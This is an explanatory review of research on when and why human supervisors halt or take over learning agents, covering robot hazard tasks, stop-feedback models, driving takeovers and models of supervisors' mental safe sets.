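# How human supervisors decide when to halt a learning agent

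## What counts as halting an agent, and how can the decision be studied?

The human supervisor of a learning agent watches a robot, a simulated character or a piece of software while training is still changing its behaviour, and can cut its activity short. Operators who train robot arms do this work, while test drivers in automated cars and programmers who let a software agent run commands on their machines do something close to it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into monitoring a system and intervening in it, and defines intervention broadly enough to include correcting an output, escalating a case or retraining the system. The decision to halt an agent is narrower and usually faster. The supervisor has to judge, while the agent is acting, whether to let it continue.

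### A small robot among hazards

Most research on learning agents uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error at collecting a numerical reward. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides a collection of simulated tasks for studying how to do this safely. In one of them, a small robot on a flat floor has to drive to a goal. When it arrives, the goal moves to a new random place and the rest of the layout stays the same. The robot should also keep out of areas called hazards, which are scattered over the floor. The version in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) has eight hazards.

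At every time step the robot is in some state, which includes its position, its speed and the locations of the goal and hazards. It then takes an action, which for the simplest robot is two numbers between −1 and 1 that together produce steering and movement. The policy gives each possible action a probability based on the state, so the same robot in the same state can act differently on different occasions. The robot receives reward as it gets closer to the goal, and more when it reaches it. Training makes the policy more likely to choose actions that have brought reward. An episode is one run from start to finish. In the variant that *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* (2022) describes, an episode ends when the robot reaches the goal or after 1,000 steps.

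Reward that comes later counts for less. A discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, shrinks each reward once for every step of delay, and the value of a state s is the total the robot can expect from there:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after it, and E is an average over everything that might happen. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, nothing else gives a reward, and γ is 0.99. The value is then about 0.61 when the goal is 50 steps away and about 0.37 when it is 100 steps away. Value rises as the robot approaches the goal and stays flat while it makes no progress. It also depends on the policy, since a good position has little value if the robot will probably get stuck.

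Ji and colleagues count each entry into a hazard as a cost, keep costs separate from reward, and accept only policies whose expected total cost stays within a set threshold. If entries were counted as negative reward instead, a robot might still take a short cut across a hazard when the reward it gained outweighed the penalty. A constraint is a limit of this kind, which the agent must respect however much reward it would gain by crossing it. A violation is an event in which the agent does cross it, such as the robot rolling into a hazard. The formal condition concerns averages over many episodes, whereas a supervisor watches one episode at a time and judges it by the robot's movements. To do this, she relies on a mental model, her idea of how the robot moves and what it will do next, which training can make out of date within the hour.

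### Stops, takeovers and approvals

If a robot swings towards a hazard, its supervisor can stop it by pressing a button that ends the episode. She can also take over, using a joystick to steer it round the hazard before handing control back. The term "intervention" covers both stops and takeovers. Under a different arrangement, the robot proposes each movement and waits for her approval before acting.

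A stop records less than other interventions do. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, treat the emergency stop as a yes-or-no signal that ends the run. They point out that it marks a behaviour as one that should not continue but does not indicate what should replace it. An observer learns only when the stop occurred and what the state was at that moment. The record is the same whether the supervisor foresaw a collision or lost patience.

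A supervisor who takes over must also choose what to do. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) describes the supervisor with two functions. One gives the probability of intervening, given the last few states and actions, and the other gives the actions the person then takes. Separating them is useful because someone may take over at the right moment and then steer badly. The supervisor must also judge when to return control to the agent. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) uses this return of control to distinguish interventions from the emergency stop. One of its examples is a self-parking car. The driver may pause it while a group of preschoolers goes by, or steer it herself to keep it off the soil around a tree. The pause is closer to a stop, since it gives no information about how the car should have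 parked.

Takeovers are less clear-cut in practice than the definition suggests. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested two ways of sharing a steering wheel in a driving simulator. In one, the automation gave up all authority once the driver's turning force passed 0.2 newton metres, and began to regain it after the force had stayed below that level for more than a second. In the other, driver and automation both pushed on the wheel throughout, so there was no single moment of takeover. The number of takeovers a study finds therefore depends partly on where its designers set a threshold.

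When an agent needs approval, the supervisor judges each action before it happens. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched a program learn Atari video games and replaced any catastrophic action with a safe one before it took effect. Actions the person didn't block went ahead. Every action was therefore labelled as blocked or not blocked, and these labels served as training data for an automatic blocker. Coding agents often ask for explicit approval instead, but users may give it without checking the request. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to run something and reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Anthropic suspects that users approve requests reflexively, but most of the requests were probably also harmless, and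 the percentages alone are not enough to separate the two explanations. Approval also requires the environment to wait for the supervisor's decision, so Saunders and colleagues had to slow the games down for the human.

### Good stops, bad stops and lead time

Whether an intervention was right depends on what the agent would have done without it. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight as signal detection, a framework from psychology that distinguishes between people's ability to tell danger from safety and their readiness to raise the alarm. Applied to stopping an agent, it gives four outcomes: the supervisor stops an agent that would have caused harm, stops one that would not have, fails to stop a harmful one, or lets a safe one continue.

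| | A violation would have followed | No violation would have followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Supervisor stops the agent** | Correct stop if it comes in time; a miss if it comes too late | False alarm |
| **Supervisor lets it run** | Miss | Correct restraint |

Lead time is the time, or number of steps, between an intervention and the violation that would have followed. If a robot would have entered a hazard at step 240 and the supervisor stopped it at step 225, the lead time is 15 steps. A false alarm has no lead time because no violation would have followed. Average lead time therefore excludes false alarms, so a supervisor who stops everything early could have a long average lead time despite raising many false alarms.

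How early a supervisor must halt an agent depends on the task. An agent's safe set consists of the states from which it can still avoid a violation, given how it is able to move, and a stop after it has left that set comes too late. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) applies a related test to simulated cars by going back one minimum reaction time from the crash, changing the driving policy, and checking whether the car can still escape. Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that a last-moment correction could avert, such as a Pong paddle about to drift into a forbidden zone. By contrast, a supervisor who waits until the loss of a point in Pong is obvious has waited too long, because the decisive error may have happened hundreds of frames earlier.

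### The outcome nobody sees

All of this assumes that somebody knows what would have happened without the stop. In live work nobody does, because the stop prevents the event that would have shown whether it was needed. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) quotes a Tesla driver who said, "You don't know if it would have turned itself because you intervened."

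When a supervisor halts an agent, no one sees what it would have done next, so a correct stop looks the same as a false alarm. When she lets the agent run, the outcome shows whether she was right, since a miss ends in a collision and correct restraint in a clean episode. She let those episodes run because they looked safe, so researchers can't use them to infer what would have happened in the ones she stopped.

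One remedy is to work out afterwards what would have happened. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) describes the general method as replaying recorded movements up to a chosen moment and then simulating forward under a changed condition. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how the driverless-car company Waymo did this for 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel. For each disengagement, meaning any exit from automated driving, engineers took the software version that had been running that day, gave it the car's position, speed and sensor readings from just before the operator acted, and simulated the next few seconds. If the simulated car overlapped with the recorded path of another road user, they replaced that path with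 one generated by a model of human collision avoidance. They needed this step because the recording doesn't show how other people would have responded to the simulated car. If the car had kept slowing for a pedestrian, for example, the driver behind would probably have slowed too.

The replays added 29 simulated contacts to the 18 actual contacts in the data, and more than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact. Only a tiny fraction of the disengagements were related to safety, so this percentage should not be read as a false-alarm rate. Waymo calls its simulations informative rather than definitive. Its model gives one fixed response to each situation, while real drivers differ in how fast they react. Waymo was also using its own model to evaluate its own cars.

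Replay is cleaner when the agent has always run in a simulator. A researcher can save the small robot's state and freeze its policy at the moment of the stop, then let it continue from that point a hundred times. If it enters a hazard in 30 of the runs, the stop prevented a violation with a probability of about 0.3. Whether the stop counts as "correct" or "a false alarm" then depends on the threshold the researcher chooses. The researcher must also choose how long each replay lasts, because a half-trained robot that drives around for long enough will hit something.

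Researchers can also fix the outcome in advance. George and colleagues had 24 drivers pass slower traffic on a simulated rural road, and in each of the eight automated trials the car followed a path that led into a motorcyclist unless the driver acted. This makes every miss visible but the task much less realistic. Participants could steer but not brake, every automated trial included a failure, and the instructions warned that the automation might cause collisions, adding "You need to intervene when it behaves unsafely." Without failure-free automated trials, the design is also poorly suited to measuring false alarms. Anthropic planted a single dangerous command among the permission requests that 1,053 paid testers saw during a coding session, and 13.6% of them refused it. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what, and the code was not their own.

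The cheapest method is to film an agent's full run, including its violation, and ask viewers to press a button when they would have stopped it. The recording shows the outcome when nobody intervenes, but pressing the button has no effect on the agent.

### Where the evidence comes from

Recordings are useful because many people can judge the same few seconds of an agent's behaviour, so any differences in their answers come from the people rather than the agent. They also make decent sample sizes practical, as in a video study with 100 volunteers. But viewers lose no work and have no robot to reset if they stop a video too early, and nothing breaks if they stop it too late. The researchers' choice of clips also determines how often danger occurs, which may be far more often than on an ordinary day.

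In live supervision studies, a person's intervention changes what happens next, but the samples are small. Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight people supervise a simulated robot arm on three tasks, which gave 24 runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. For any question about how people differ, the sample size is still eight. They worked in simulation because trials on physical robots are slow and expensive, and for each task they trained a separate reference policy and used it to calculate the value of the states in which people took over. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, used a physical robot and ten participants aged 20 to 28, who intervened about 30–40% of the time. Each such experiment uses a different agent, so the intervention rate reflects the robot's competence at least as much as human caution.

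A study's instructions can make the decision for the supervisor. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), one operator did all the training, and a written procedure required the operator to take over completely for the first three to five episodes and to give a full demonstration after five failures in a row. This is a sensible way to compare algorithms fairly, but it provides almost no evidence of when people choose to step in, because the procedure largely determined the timing.

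Usage logs record people doing real work with something to lose, on a scale no laboratory can match. Test vehicles covered more than 9 million miles on California's public roads in the year to November 2025, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), an announcement from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Anthropic has analysed millions of interactions with software agents, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

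Law or convenience often determines what a log leaves out. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as an exit from automated mode after a detected failure or when safe operation required one, so reports could omit a driver who took over out of impatience. The reports also exclude driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's, in which the human remains the driver. California's Department of Motor Vehicles warns against using the reports to compare companies. In February 2026 it proposed replacing them with measures such as hard braking, and it adopted new vehicle rules that April.

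Logs don't record why people halt an agent, so researchers have to ask them. Nordhoff and De Winter interviewed 103 Tesla users, whose reasons included fear of a crash, but also embarrassment, hurry and the pleasure of driving. They recruited through online forums for Tesla owners and similar communities, and 91% of the respondents were men.

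## How close to a violation do people stop the agent?

Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023) come closest to answering this question in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*. They showed 100 volunteers nine videos of a simulated agent, very like the robot described above, driving among hazards. For each video, the volunteers said whether they would stop the agent and, if so, at which time step.

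Each video showed one episode of 5,000 steps. The floor had one goal and five evenly spaced hazards, which stayed in the same places across videos, but the agent's starting position varied. Poletti and colleagues had trained the agent to reach the goal as fast as possible and had given it no reason to avoid the hazards, but it never hit more than one in a video.

The survey ran online, and the three-page paper does not reproduce the instructions, so it is unclear how the volunteers learned what counted as a hazard or whether they could rewind. Rewinding matters for timing because someone who has watched to the end knows whether and where the agent collided, and can pick a moment just before the collision. A supervisor watching live has to decide without knowing the outcome.

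A conference poster of the same work, *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback* (Tschiatschek, Poletti and Testolin, 2023), plots the share of volunteers who would have stopped the agent in each video and the step at which the agent collided. It marks collisions in eight of the nine videos. Every stop in the other video was a false alarm, but one video is far too little to estimate how often people stop a harmless agent.

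Neither the paper nor the poster gives an average lead time, although the survey collected the data needed to calculate one. Poletti and colleagues refer readers to an extended technical report for the analysis of individual volunteers, but the University of Padua's repository record has only the short paper attached, and the University of Vienna's record does not offer the report either. There seems to be no public account of how consistent each volunteer was from one video to the next, or how much the cautious volunteers differed from the rest.

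### A formula for worry and foresight

The survey's main purpose was to check a mathematical model of the stop decision. In the model, the probability that a supervisor stops the agent in state s, when it follows policy π, is

P(stop | s, π) = 1 − exp(−α · E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …])

The bracketed term has the same form as the value of a state, with danger in place of reward. Each c is the cost of the agent's action at one step, which is zero on open floor and positive in a hazard. The discount factor γ is the supervisor's and may differ from the one used to train the agent. A distant collision weighs almost as much as an immediate one when γ is close to 1, but only the next few steps count when γ is low. The poster writes γ as β and describes it as the supervisor's horizon for reasoning into the future.

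The other parameter, α, called "worriedness" in the poster, multiplies the whole expected cost. If two supervisors foresee the same danger, the one with the larger α is more likely to press the button. The outer expression, 1 − exp(−x), converts this product, x, into a probability. The probability is 0 when the supervisor expects no cost, roughly x when x is small, and close to 1 when x is large.

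Suppose that α is 1 and the robot will certainly enter a hazard ten steps from now, at a cost of 1, and faces no other hazard. The discounted cost is γ¹⁰. For a far-sighted supervisor with γ = 0.98, this is about 0.82, and she stops the robot at this step with probability 1 − exp(−0.82), or 0.56. With γ = 0.9 the probability is 0.29, and with γ = 0.7 it is 0.03. Uncertainty about the robot's path lowers these figures. If the far-sighted supervisor gives the robot only a 30% chance of entering the hazard, her expected cost falls to about 0.25 and her probability of stopping it to 0.22.

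When the supervisor stops the agent depends on the policy she believes it has. If that belief is out of date, she will expect collisions that the agent has learned to avoid, or overlook new ones, and she will time her stops badly even if she follows the formula perfectly.

These are the chances at one step, and the supervisor in the model gets a fresh chance at every step. The learning procedure on the poster works this way: at each step it draws a stop or no stop from the formula and ends the episode at the first stop. A robot that drives straight at a hazard from far away therefore has to survive a long series of draws. Multiplying the chances of surviving each one gives a simple expression for the probability that the supervisor has still not stopped it when it is k steps from the hazard:

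exp(−α · γᵏ / (1 − γ))

The table applies this to the four values of γ that Poletti and colleagues compared with their volunteers, again with α = 1 and a collision that is certain to happen and carries a penalty of 1. The last column gives the lead time that at least half of such supervisors would reach or exceed.

| γ | Chance of a stop at the step ten steps before the hazard | Chance that the stop has come by then | Median lead time, in steps |
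|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.56 | more than 0.99 | 211 |
| 0.97 | 0.52 | more than 0.99 | 127 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.97 | 25 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 4 |

The supervisor with γ = 0.98 would hardly ever let the robot get within ten steps of the hazard. Small changes in γ near 1 greatly affect the lead time, whereas doubling α to 2 at γ = 0.9 only raises the median from 25 steps to 31.

The repeated draws also create a problem. If an agent always carries a slight risk, with an expected discounted cost of 0.001 at every step, the chance of a stop is 0.1% at each step but more than 99% over an episode of 5,000 steps. Under the formula, nearly everyone would eventually stop such an agent if the video were long enough. A real supervisor who has decided that the agent looks fine probably doesn't reconsider from scratch thousands of times.

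### How well the formula fits the volunteers

Poletti and colleagues held α at 1, used the formula to generate stop times for each of the four values of γ, and plotted them beside the volunteers' answers for the first four videos. The volunteers' median stop time was close to at least one of the four generated times in every video except the second. The researchers conclude that the model can approximate human stops in the other three.

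This test is lenient because any of four values of γ can bring the formula close to the median, and the best value may differ between videos. If γ describes how far ahead people look, it should stay about the same when the same 100 people watch the next video. A stricter test would choose α and γ using some of the videos and predict the stop times in the others. Because α is fixed, the test also can't rule out that a more worried supervisor with a shorter horizon would have produced the same times.

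The comparison uses medians, which do not show how much the volunteers differed. The plots for the first and third videos cover 800 and 600 steps, but those for the second and fourth cover 2,500 and 2,000. The wider spreads are hard to explain as disagreement over the last moments before a collision. Some volunteers may have reacted to an earlier close pass that others ignored, in which case a single median describes neither group well. The times also come only from volunteers who said they would stop the agent. The formula also predicts the probability that an agent will finish an episode without a stop, but the published comparison does not test that prediction.

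Neither the formula nor the survey accounts for the inconvenience of a wrong stop, so their agreement is weak evidence about when an operator would stop the arm if they had to walk across the laboratory and reset it each time.

Another difficulty is the lack of a competitor. Any rule that tends to stop the agent shortly before a collision might have come close to the same medians, including one as crude as "stop when the robot is within half a metre of a hazard". Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, had already proposed a model that works in the opposite direction. Their supervisor keeps a running total C of the costs the agent has incurred so far and stops it at each step with probability

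1 / (1 + exp(b − C))

where b sets how tolerant she is at the start. With b = 4, the chance of a stop is about 0.02 per step while the agent's record is clean and 0.5 once the total reaches 4. Costs can be negative, so good behaviour can make up for earlier mistakes, and in the version they built for larger problems the supervisor forgets costs older than a fixed number of steps.

The two models differ most when an agent that has not yet hit a hazard is heading straight for one. In Poletti and colleagues' model, the chance of a stop rises with every step. In Tennenholtz and colleagues' model, it stays at its starting level until the agent hits the hazard, unless getting near a hazard already counts as a cost. The models also differ when an agent has just hit several hazards and now faces open floor, where only Tennenholtz and colleagues' model predicts a stop. Videos with at most one collision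 each are poorly suited to detecting this effect of past collisions. Tennenholtz and colleagues tested their method on stops made by people in a driving game, but they measured the reward that the trained agents earned, not how well the method predicted the moment of each stop.

Poletti and colleagues also used their formula to train an agent, with stops from a simulated supervisor. The supervisor had α = 1 and γ = 0.8, so on a straight approach it would usually act at least eight steps before the hazard. A standard agent with 500 rounds of training interacted with this supervisor 100 times, receiving ten pieces of feedback each time. From where it was and wasn't stopped, the agent estimated which situations were costly and adjusted its policy to avoid them. It then collected about five times as much reward as the best-trained standard agent, which had 5,500 rounds of training but no feedback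 about hazards. Because the agent learned using the same formula that produced the stops, the experiment shows that the method works when the supervisor follows that formula exactly, but provides no further evidence that people follow it.

### Live responses to robots

More recent experiments have recorded people's responses as they happened, generally with robots that were not learning from the person watching. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) is the closest in design to the video survey. Its 27 participants, staff and doctoral students at two Australian research institutions, watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels. The researchers had recorded the robot's behaviour beforehand, so everyone saw the same run until they stepped in. The researchers asked participants to help the robot explore efficiently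 and to step in when they thought it necessary. Participants stepped in by marking a point on the map for the robot to drive to. They could do so once per tunnel, and stepping in ended the simulation.

Jiang and colleagues planned a failure in every run and timed each intervention relative to the failure point, when the robot had been stuck for ten seconds. The 11 novices intervened earliest. The 11 participants with some background in robotics and the five experienced operators intervened closer to the failure point. Their comments suggest that experienced operators waited because they knew the robot sometimes freed itself, while novices reacted to visible signs such as the robot standing still near a wall.

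The direction of this result is plausible, but the analysis overstates its certainty by treating the 108 interventions as independent, although each person contributed four. The comparison between novices and experts rests on 27 people, five of them experts. The choice of tunnel also affected timing more than expertise did. Failure meant getting stuck, so waiting risked no damage. An expert who gives a stalled robot another ten seconds might stop one rolling towards a ledge much sooner.

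People also differ in when they stop an agent if they only have to speak. In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), 33 participants said "stop" when they saw a robot making a mistake. For errors in the first step of the task, the average stop came 5.5 seconds in when the robot had ordinary artificial eyes, and 4.7 seconds in when its eyes displayed what it was attending to. For errors in the second step, the averages were 15.8 and 14.6 seconds. Stop times varied far more within a display than the averages differed between displays. With ordinary eyes, stops for first-step errors came between 2.5 and 12.7 seconds in. If the displayed target explains the earlier stops, people were partly waiting for evidence of what the robot intended. This is compatible with the model of Poletti and colleagues, in which a supervisor who is unsure of the agent's policy expects a smaller loss from it and holds back.

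### How near people let a robot come

Physical distance is easier to measure when the supervisor is also the person at risk. In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026) had a humanoid robot walk straight towards 41 seated participants, most of them from a university community and in their twenties. The robot was 1.18 metres tall and weighed about 30 kilograms. It started 3.5 metres away and moved at a steady 0.4 metres per second. Participants held a mouse and were to press the button when the robot reached the closest distance they still found comfortable. Each did this eight times, with four arm postures in a narrow and a wide room.

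The robot came to rest an average of 62 centimetres from the centre of the participant's chair in the narrow room and 66 in the wide one when its arms were at its sides. When its arms were stretched straight forward, the average was 98 centimetres in both rooms. At its walking speed, the robot would have taken about 1.6 to 2.5 seconds more to cover these distances.

People only partly allowed for the robot's reach. Its outstretched hands were 45 centimetres in front of its torso, but participants stopped it only 31 to 36 centimetres farther away than when its arms were down. Its hands therefore came 9 to 14 centimetres closer to them than its torso had with the arms down. The results don't fit a rule of keeping a fixed distance from either the robot's nearest part or its torso. Gao and colleagues note that they cannot tell from their design which part of the robot people were judging by,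 or whether people were responding to its posture as a whole.

Gao and colleagues calculated the distance within which 80% of the recorded stops fell, which was 88 centimetres with the arms down and 147 with them outstretched. In the outstretched posture, one stop in five therefore came at 1.5 times the average distance or more. Of the 41 participants, 36 said the robot's proximity made them feel more constrained in the narrow room, but room size had no detectable effect on stopping distance, so discomfort can evidently grow without changing when people stop the robot.

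Two features of the experiment limit what we can learn from it about supervision. The instruction was about comfort, so a stop did not mean that the participant expected a collision. The distance was recorded where the robot came to rest, after the software had passed on the button press, so the participant had decided to stop it somewhat earlier and farther away. An older industrial study, *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast*, used a related measure for emergencies, the distance an arm travelled past its expected stopping point before someone hit the button. Any such distance depends on reaction time and the speed of the machine as well as the person's judgement of danger.

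A person operating a real emergency stop may also be reluctant to interrupt, which Poletti and colleagues' formula leaves out. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes a workshop in February 2024 in which dancers moved with robot arms while other people held the stop buttons. One operator pressed hers when the end of an arm came close to a dancer's left thigh, and apologised at once. She said afterwards that she had not been sure she had pressed the button properly, and had worried about shutting the robot down while the dancer was enjoying the session. An audience member remarked that the arm had been "very close". This is a single incident, and the account does not give the distance.

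### Time to collision on the road

Cars provide by far the largest set of measurements. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers from systems that steer and control speed while the driver keeps watch. The drivers were on ordinary journeys, and no experimenter told them when to intervene. To exclude planned manoeuvres, reviewers removed takeovers in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes, or stop at a light or sign, leaving 6,206.

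Time to collision is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed, so a car 30 metres behind and closing at 3 metres per second has 10 seconds. The median of the lowest time to collision was 12.8 seconds in the five seconds before the system switched off and 8.7 seconds in the five seconds after. So at least half of the drivers who were closing on another vehicle took over when a crash was more than twelve seconds away at current speeds.

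That figure is a time to collision, which measures how urgent the situation looked and is not strictly a lead time. It is calculated as if neither vehicle will change its speed, but the car's own system might well have braked and prevented a crash. The figure therefore doesn't show whether the driver needed to act.

Some takeovers had much smaller margins. Wang and Zhou separately reviewed 749 cases that stood out for small margins, unusual motion or strong reactions by the driver. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. The lowest time to collision after these 323 takeovers had a median of 2.5 seconds and was below 2 seconds in 40% of them. Because the reviewers picked the cases partly for their small margins, these figures don't measure how common such close calls are.

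The danger usually peaked after the driver had acted. In 78.5% of the 2,031 takeovers where the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off, the minimum time to collision was lower in the next five seconds than in the previous five. When the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off, because braking takes time to slow the car. A study that records only the closest approach will therefore understate how cautious drivers were. The start of a takeover also depends on how it is defined, because in about two thirds of takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began before the system disengaged, though typically by less than a tenth of a second.

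Wang and Zhou also tried to predict these moments. They used looming, which is the closing speed divided by the gap, or the inverse of the time to collision. Looming is 0.1 per second for the car 10 seconds from a collision and 0.2 for one 5 seconds away. From 822 cases in which the driver kept following the same vehicle after taking over, they estimated how strongly people brake at a given level of looming, speed and distance. They then simulated what a driver with those habits would have done over one second in the period before a takeover, starting from the car's actual position and speed. If looming was higher for the real car than for the simulated one at the end of that second, they called the difference excess looming. It measures how much the automated car's approach differed from the way a person would have handled it.

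Unlike most of the work described so far, this analysis included occasions when people let the system continue. It covered 1,887 episodes in which a car began to close on the one ahead. In 308 of them, the driver or the car disengaged the system within three seconds. For each additional 0.01 per second of excess looming, the odds of a disengagement in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher, after allowing for the current looming, the closing speed and other factors. Excess looming is about 0.01 per second when a car has 9.1 seconds to collision and the simulated driver would have had 10.

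However, excess looming added little as a predictor. When Wang and Zhou included it in their model, a standard score for how well the model ranks moments with a disengagement above moments without one rose from 0.756 to 0.765, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of what the model could predict about the timing came from measurements such as how fast the car was closing at that moment. A driver can see these directly, whereas the supervisor in Poletti and colleagues' formula has to imagine what the car will do next.

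## Why do people stop agents that were in no danger?

A supervisor has to predict what a robot will do next, and her prediction can be wrong. If she thinks the robot turns or brakes less sharply than it really does, she will sometimes step in while it still has room to avoid an obstacle. McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018) modeled this idea mathematically in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*. They propose that supervisors have a mental boundary between safe and unsafe situations and intervene when a robot crosses it. Because the boundary comes from the supervisor's mental model, a robot can cross it without being in danger.

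The proposal draws on cognitive science research that models people's predictions about moving objects as noisy mental simulations. A supervisor would run a similar simulation of the robot to judge whether it can still avoid danger.

### From the obstacle to the safe set

The construction starts with the keep-out set, which consists of all the states in which the robot is touching the obstacle. For the small robot among hazards, these are the states in which it is inside a hazard.

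In some states outside the keep-out set, the robot can no longer avoid entering it. For example, a fast robot one centimetre from a wall will hit it whatever it does. The backward-reachable set consists of the keep-out set plus every state from which the robot can't be guaranteed to stay out of it. The calculation assumes that the robot steers and brakes as well as possible, but that disturbances, such as a slippery patch of floor, push it towards the obstacle as hard as possible. The set therefore includes any state where this worst case ends in a collision, even if the robot would usually avoid one.

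The states that remain form the safe set.

McPherson and colleagues calculate the boundary from a function V, which gives the smallest distance to the obstacle that the robot can be sure of keeping from now on:

V(x) = max over controls, min over disturbances, of the smallest future distance to the obstacle

Here x is the robot's current state, and distances inside the obstacle count as negative. The safe set contains every state where V is zero or more. McPherson and colleagues call V a value function, but V has nothing to do with reward, and "guaranteed clearance" describes it better.

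Guaranteed clearance depends on what the robot is able to do, regardless of its policy. In Poletti and colleagues' model, by contrast, the supervisor's worry depends on the policy she believes the agent has. If a robot has learned in training to swerve reliably at the last moment, a supervisor who judges by guaranteed clearance will keep halting it, because she reacts to how little room it has left, no matter how well it uses that room.

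The supervisor's version differs from the true one in three ways. She calculates clearance with the dynamics she believes the robot has, which gives her own function V_S. She adds a margin μ, the clearance she wants to keep in hand. Her judgement also contains a random error w, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. She intervenes when

V_S(x) + w ≤ μ

### A braking example

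In an invented example, a robot drives straight at a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². Its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its braking rate, or 4/4 = 1 metre, so it leaves the true safe set when it is 1 metre from the wall.

Suppose a robot is driving toward a wall at 2 m/s and needs 1 metre to stop. Its supervisor believes it brakes at only 1 m/s², so she thinks it needs 2 metres. She adds a margin of 0.5 metres and intervenes at 2.5 metres. Any intervention between 2.5 metres and 1 metre is a false alarm if the robot has detected the wall and would have braked in time, but correct if it hasn't detected the wall. She often can't tell which case she is in, and she has little time to find out, since the robot covers that stretch in three quarters of a second.

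Judgement errors scatter her interventions around 2.5 metres, and with σ at 0.3 metres, about 95% of them would fall between 1.9 and 3.1 metres. If half a second also passes between her decision and the button press, the robot travels another metre, so a decision at 2.5 metres is recorded as an intervention at 1.5. McPherson and colleagues treat variation in reaction time as part of the noise, but the model has no separate term for the average delay, so a slow supervisor looks like one with a smaller margin.

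### Estimating what a supervisor believes

A single intervention doesn't reveal both how well a supervisor thinks the robot brakes and how much margin she wants. Suppose two supervisors both intervene at 2.5 metres when the robot approaches at 2 metres per second. The first believes that it brakes at 1 m/s² and wants 0.5 metres to spare, while the second knows that it brakes at 2 m/s² and wants 1.5 metres to spare. Their behaviour differs at other speeds. When the robot approaches at 1 metre per second, the first intervenes at 1 metre and the second at 1.75 metres.

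McPherson and colleagues use this kind of variation to estimate both quantities by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the recorded interventions most probable. For each belief in a library of candidates, they calculate the clearance that a person with that belief would have seen at every intervention point. The average of these clearances is the best estimate of μ under that belief, and their standard deviation is the best estimate of σ. They then pick the belief with the highest likelihood.

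Suppose the supervisor in the braking example makes six interventions, and there are two candidate beliefs.

| | Distance to the wall (m) | Clearance if she believes 1 m/s² (m) | Clearance if she believes 2 m/s² (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot at 2 m/s** | 2.3, 2.5, 2.7 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 1.3, 1.5, 1.7 |
| **Robot at 1 m/s** | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 |
| **Average (estimate of μ)** | | 0.5 | 1.13 |
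| **Standard deviation (estimate of σ)** | | 0.13 | 0.40 |

With p interventions, a belief's maximum likelihood is proportional to 1/σᵖ, so the best-fitting belief is the one under which the person's interventions look most consistent. Here the six interventions are about 840 times as probable under the belief in weak braking as under the correct belief.

The method can mislead when robots avoid obstacles by turning. If a candidate robot can hardly turn, its guaranteed clearance barely changes as it drives straight at an obstacle. Interventions at very different distances then get similar scores, so even a person who intervened erratically looks consistent if she is assumed to believe the robot can hardly turn. Having the robot approach obstacles from a variety of angles reduces this problem.

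### Robots that respect the supervisor's boundary

McPherson and colleagues recruited 12 people aged 18 to 29 to supervise simulated vehicles on a computer screen. The vehicles moved at a constant speed and could only steer, so a person's belief about the vehicles' agility was a belief about one number, their maximum turning rate.

Each participant drove a vehicle with the keyboard for one minute, then watched vehicles heading towards an obstacle and decided where to intervene to avoid a crash. *Towards Mutual Understanding between Mortals and Machines in Motion for Safety* (McPherson, 2022), a dissertation that retells the study, compares the second phase to seeing when people flinch in a game of chicken. The researchers fitted a safe set to each person's interventions. In the one example they show in detail, the best fit was a maximum turn rate of 0.75, against a true maximum of 1, so that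 person treated the vehicle as if its tightest turning circle were a third wider than it was.

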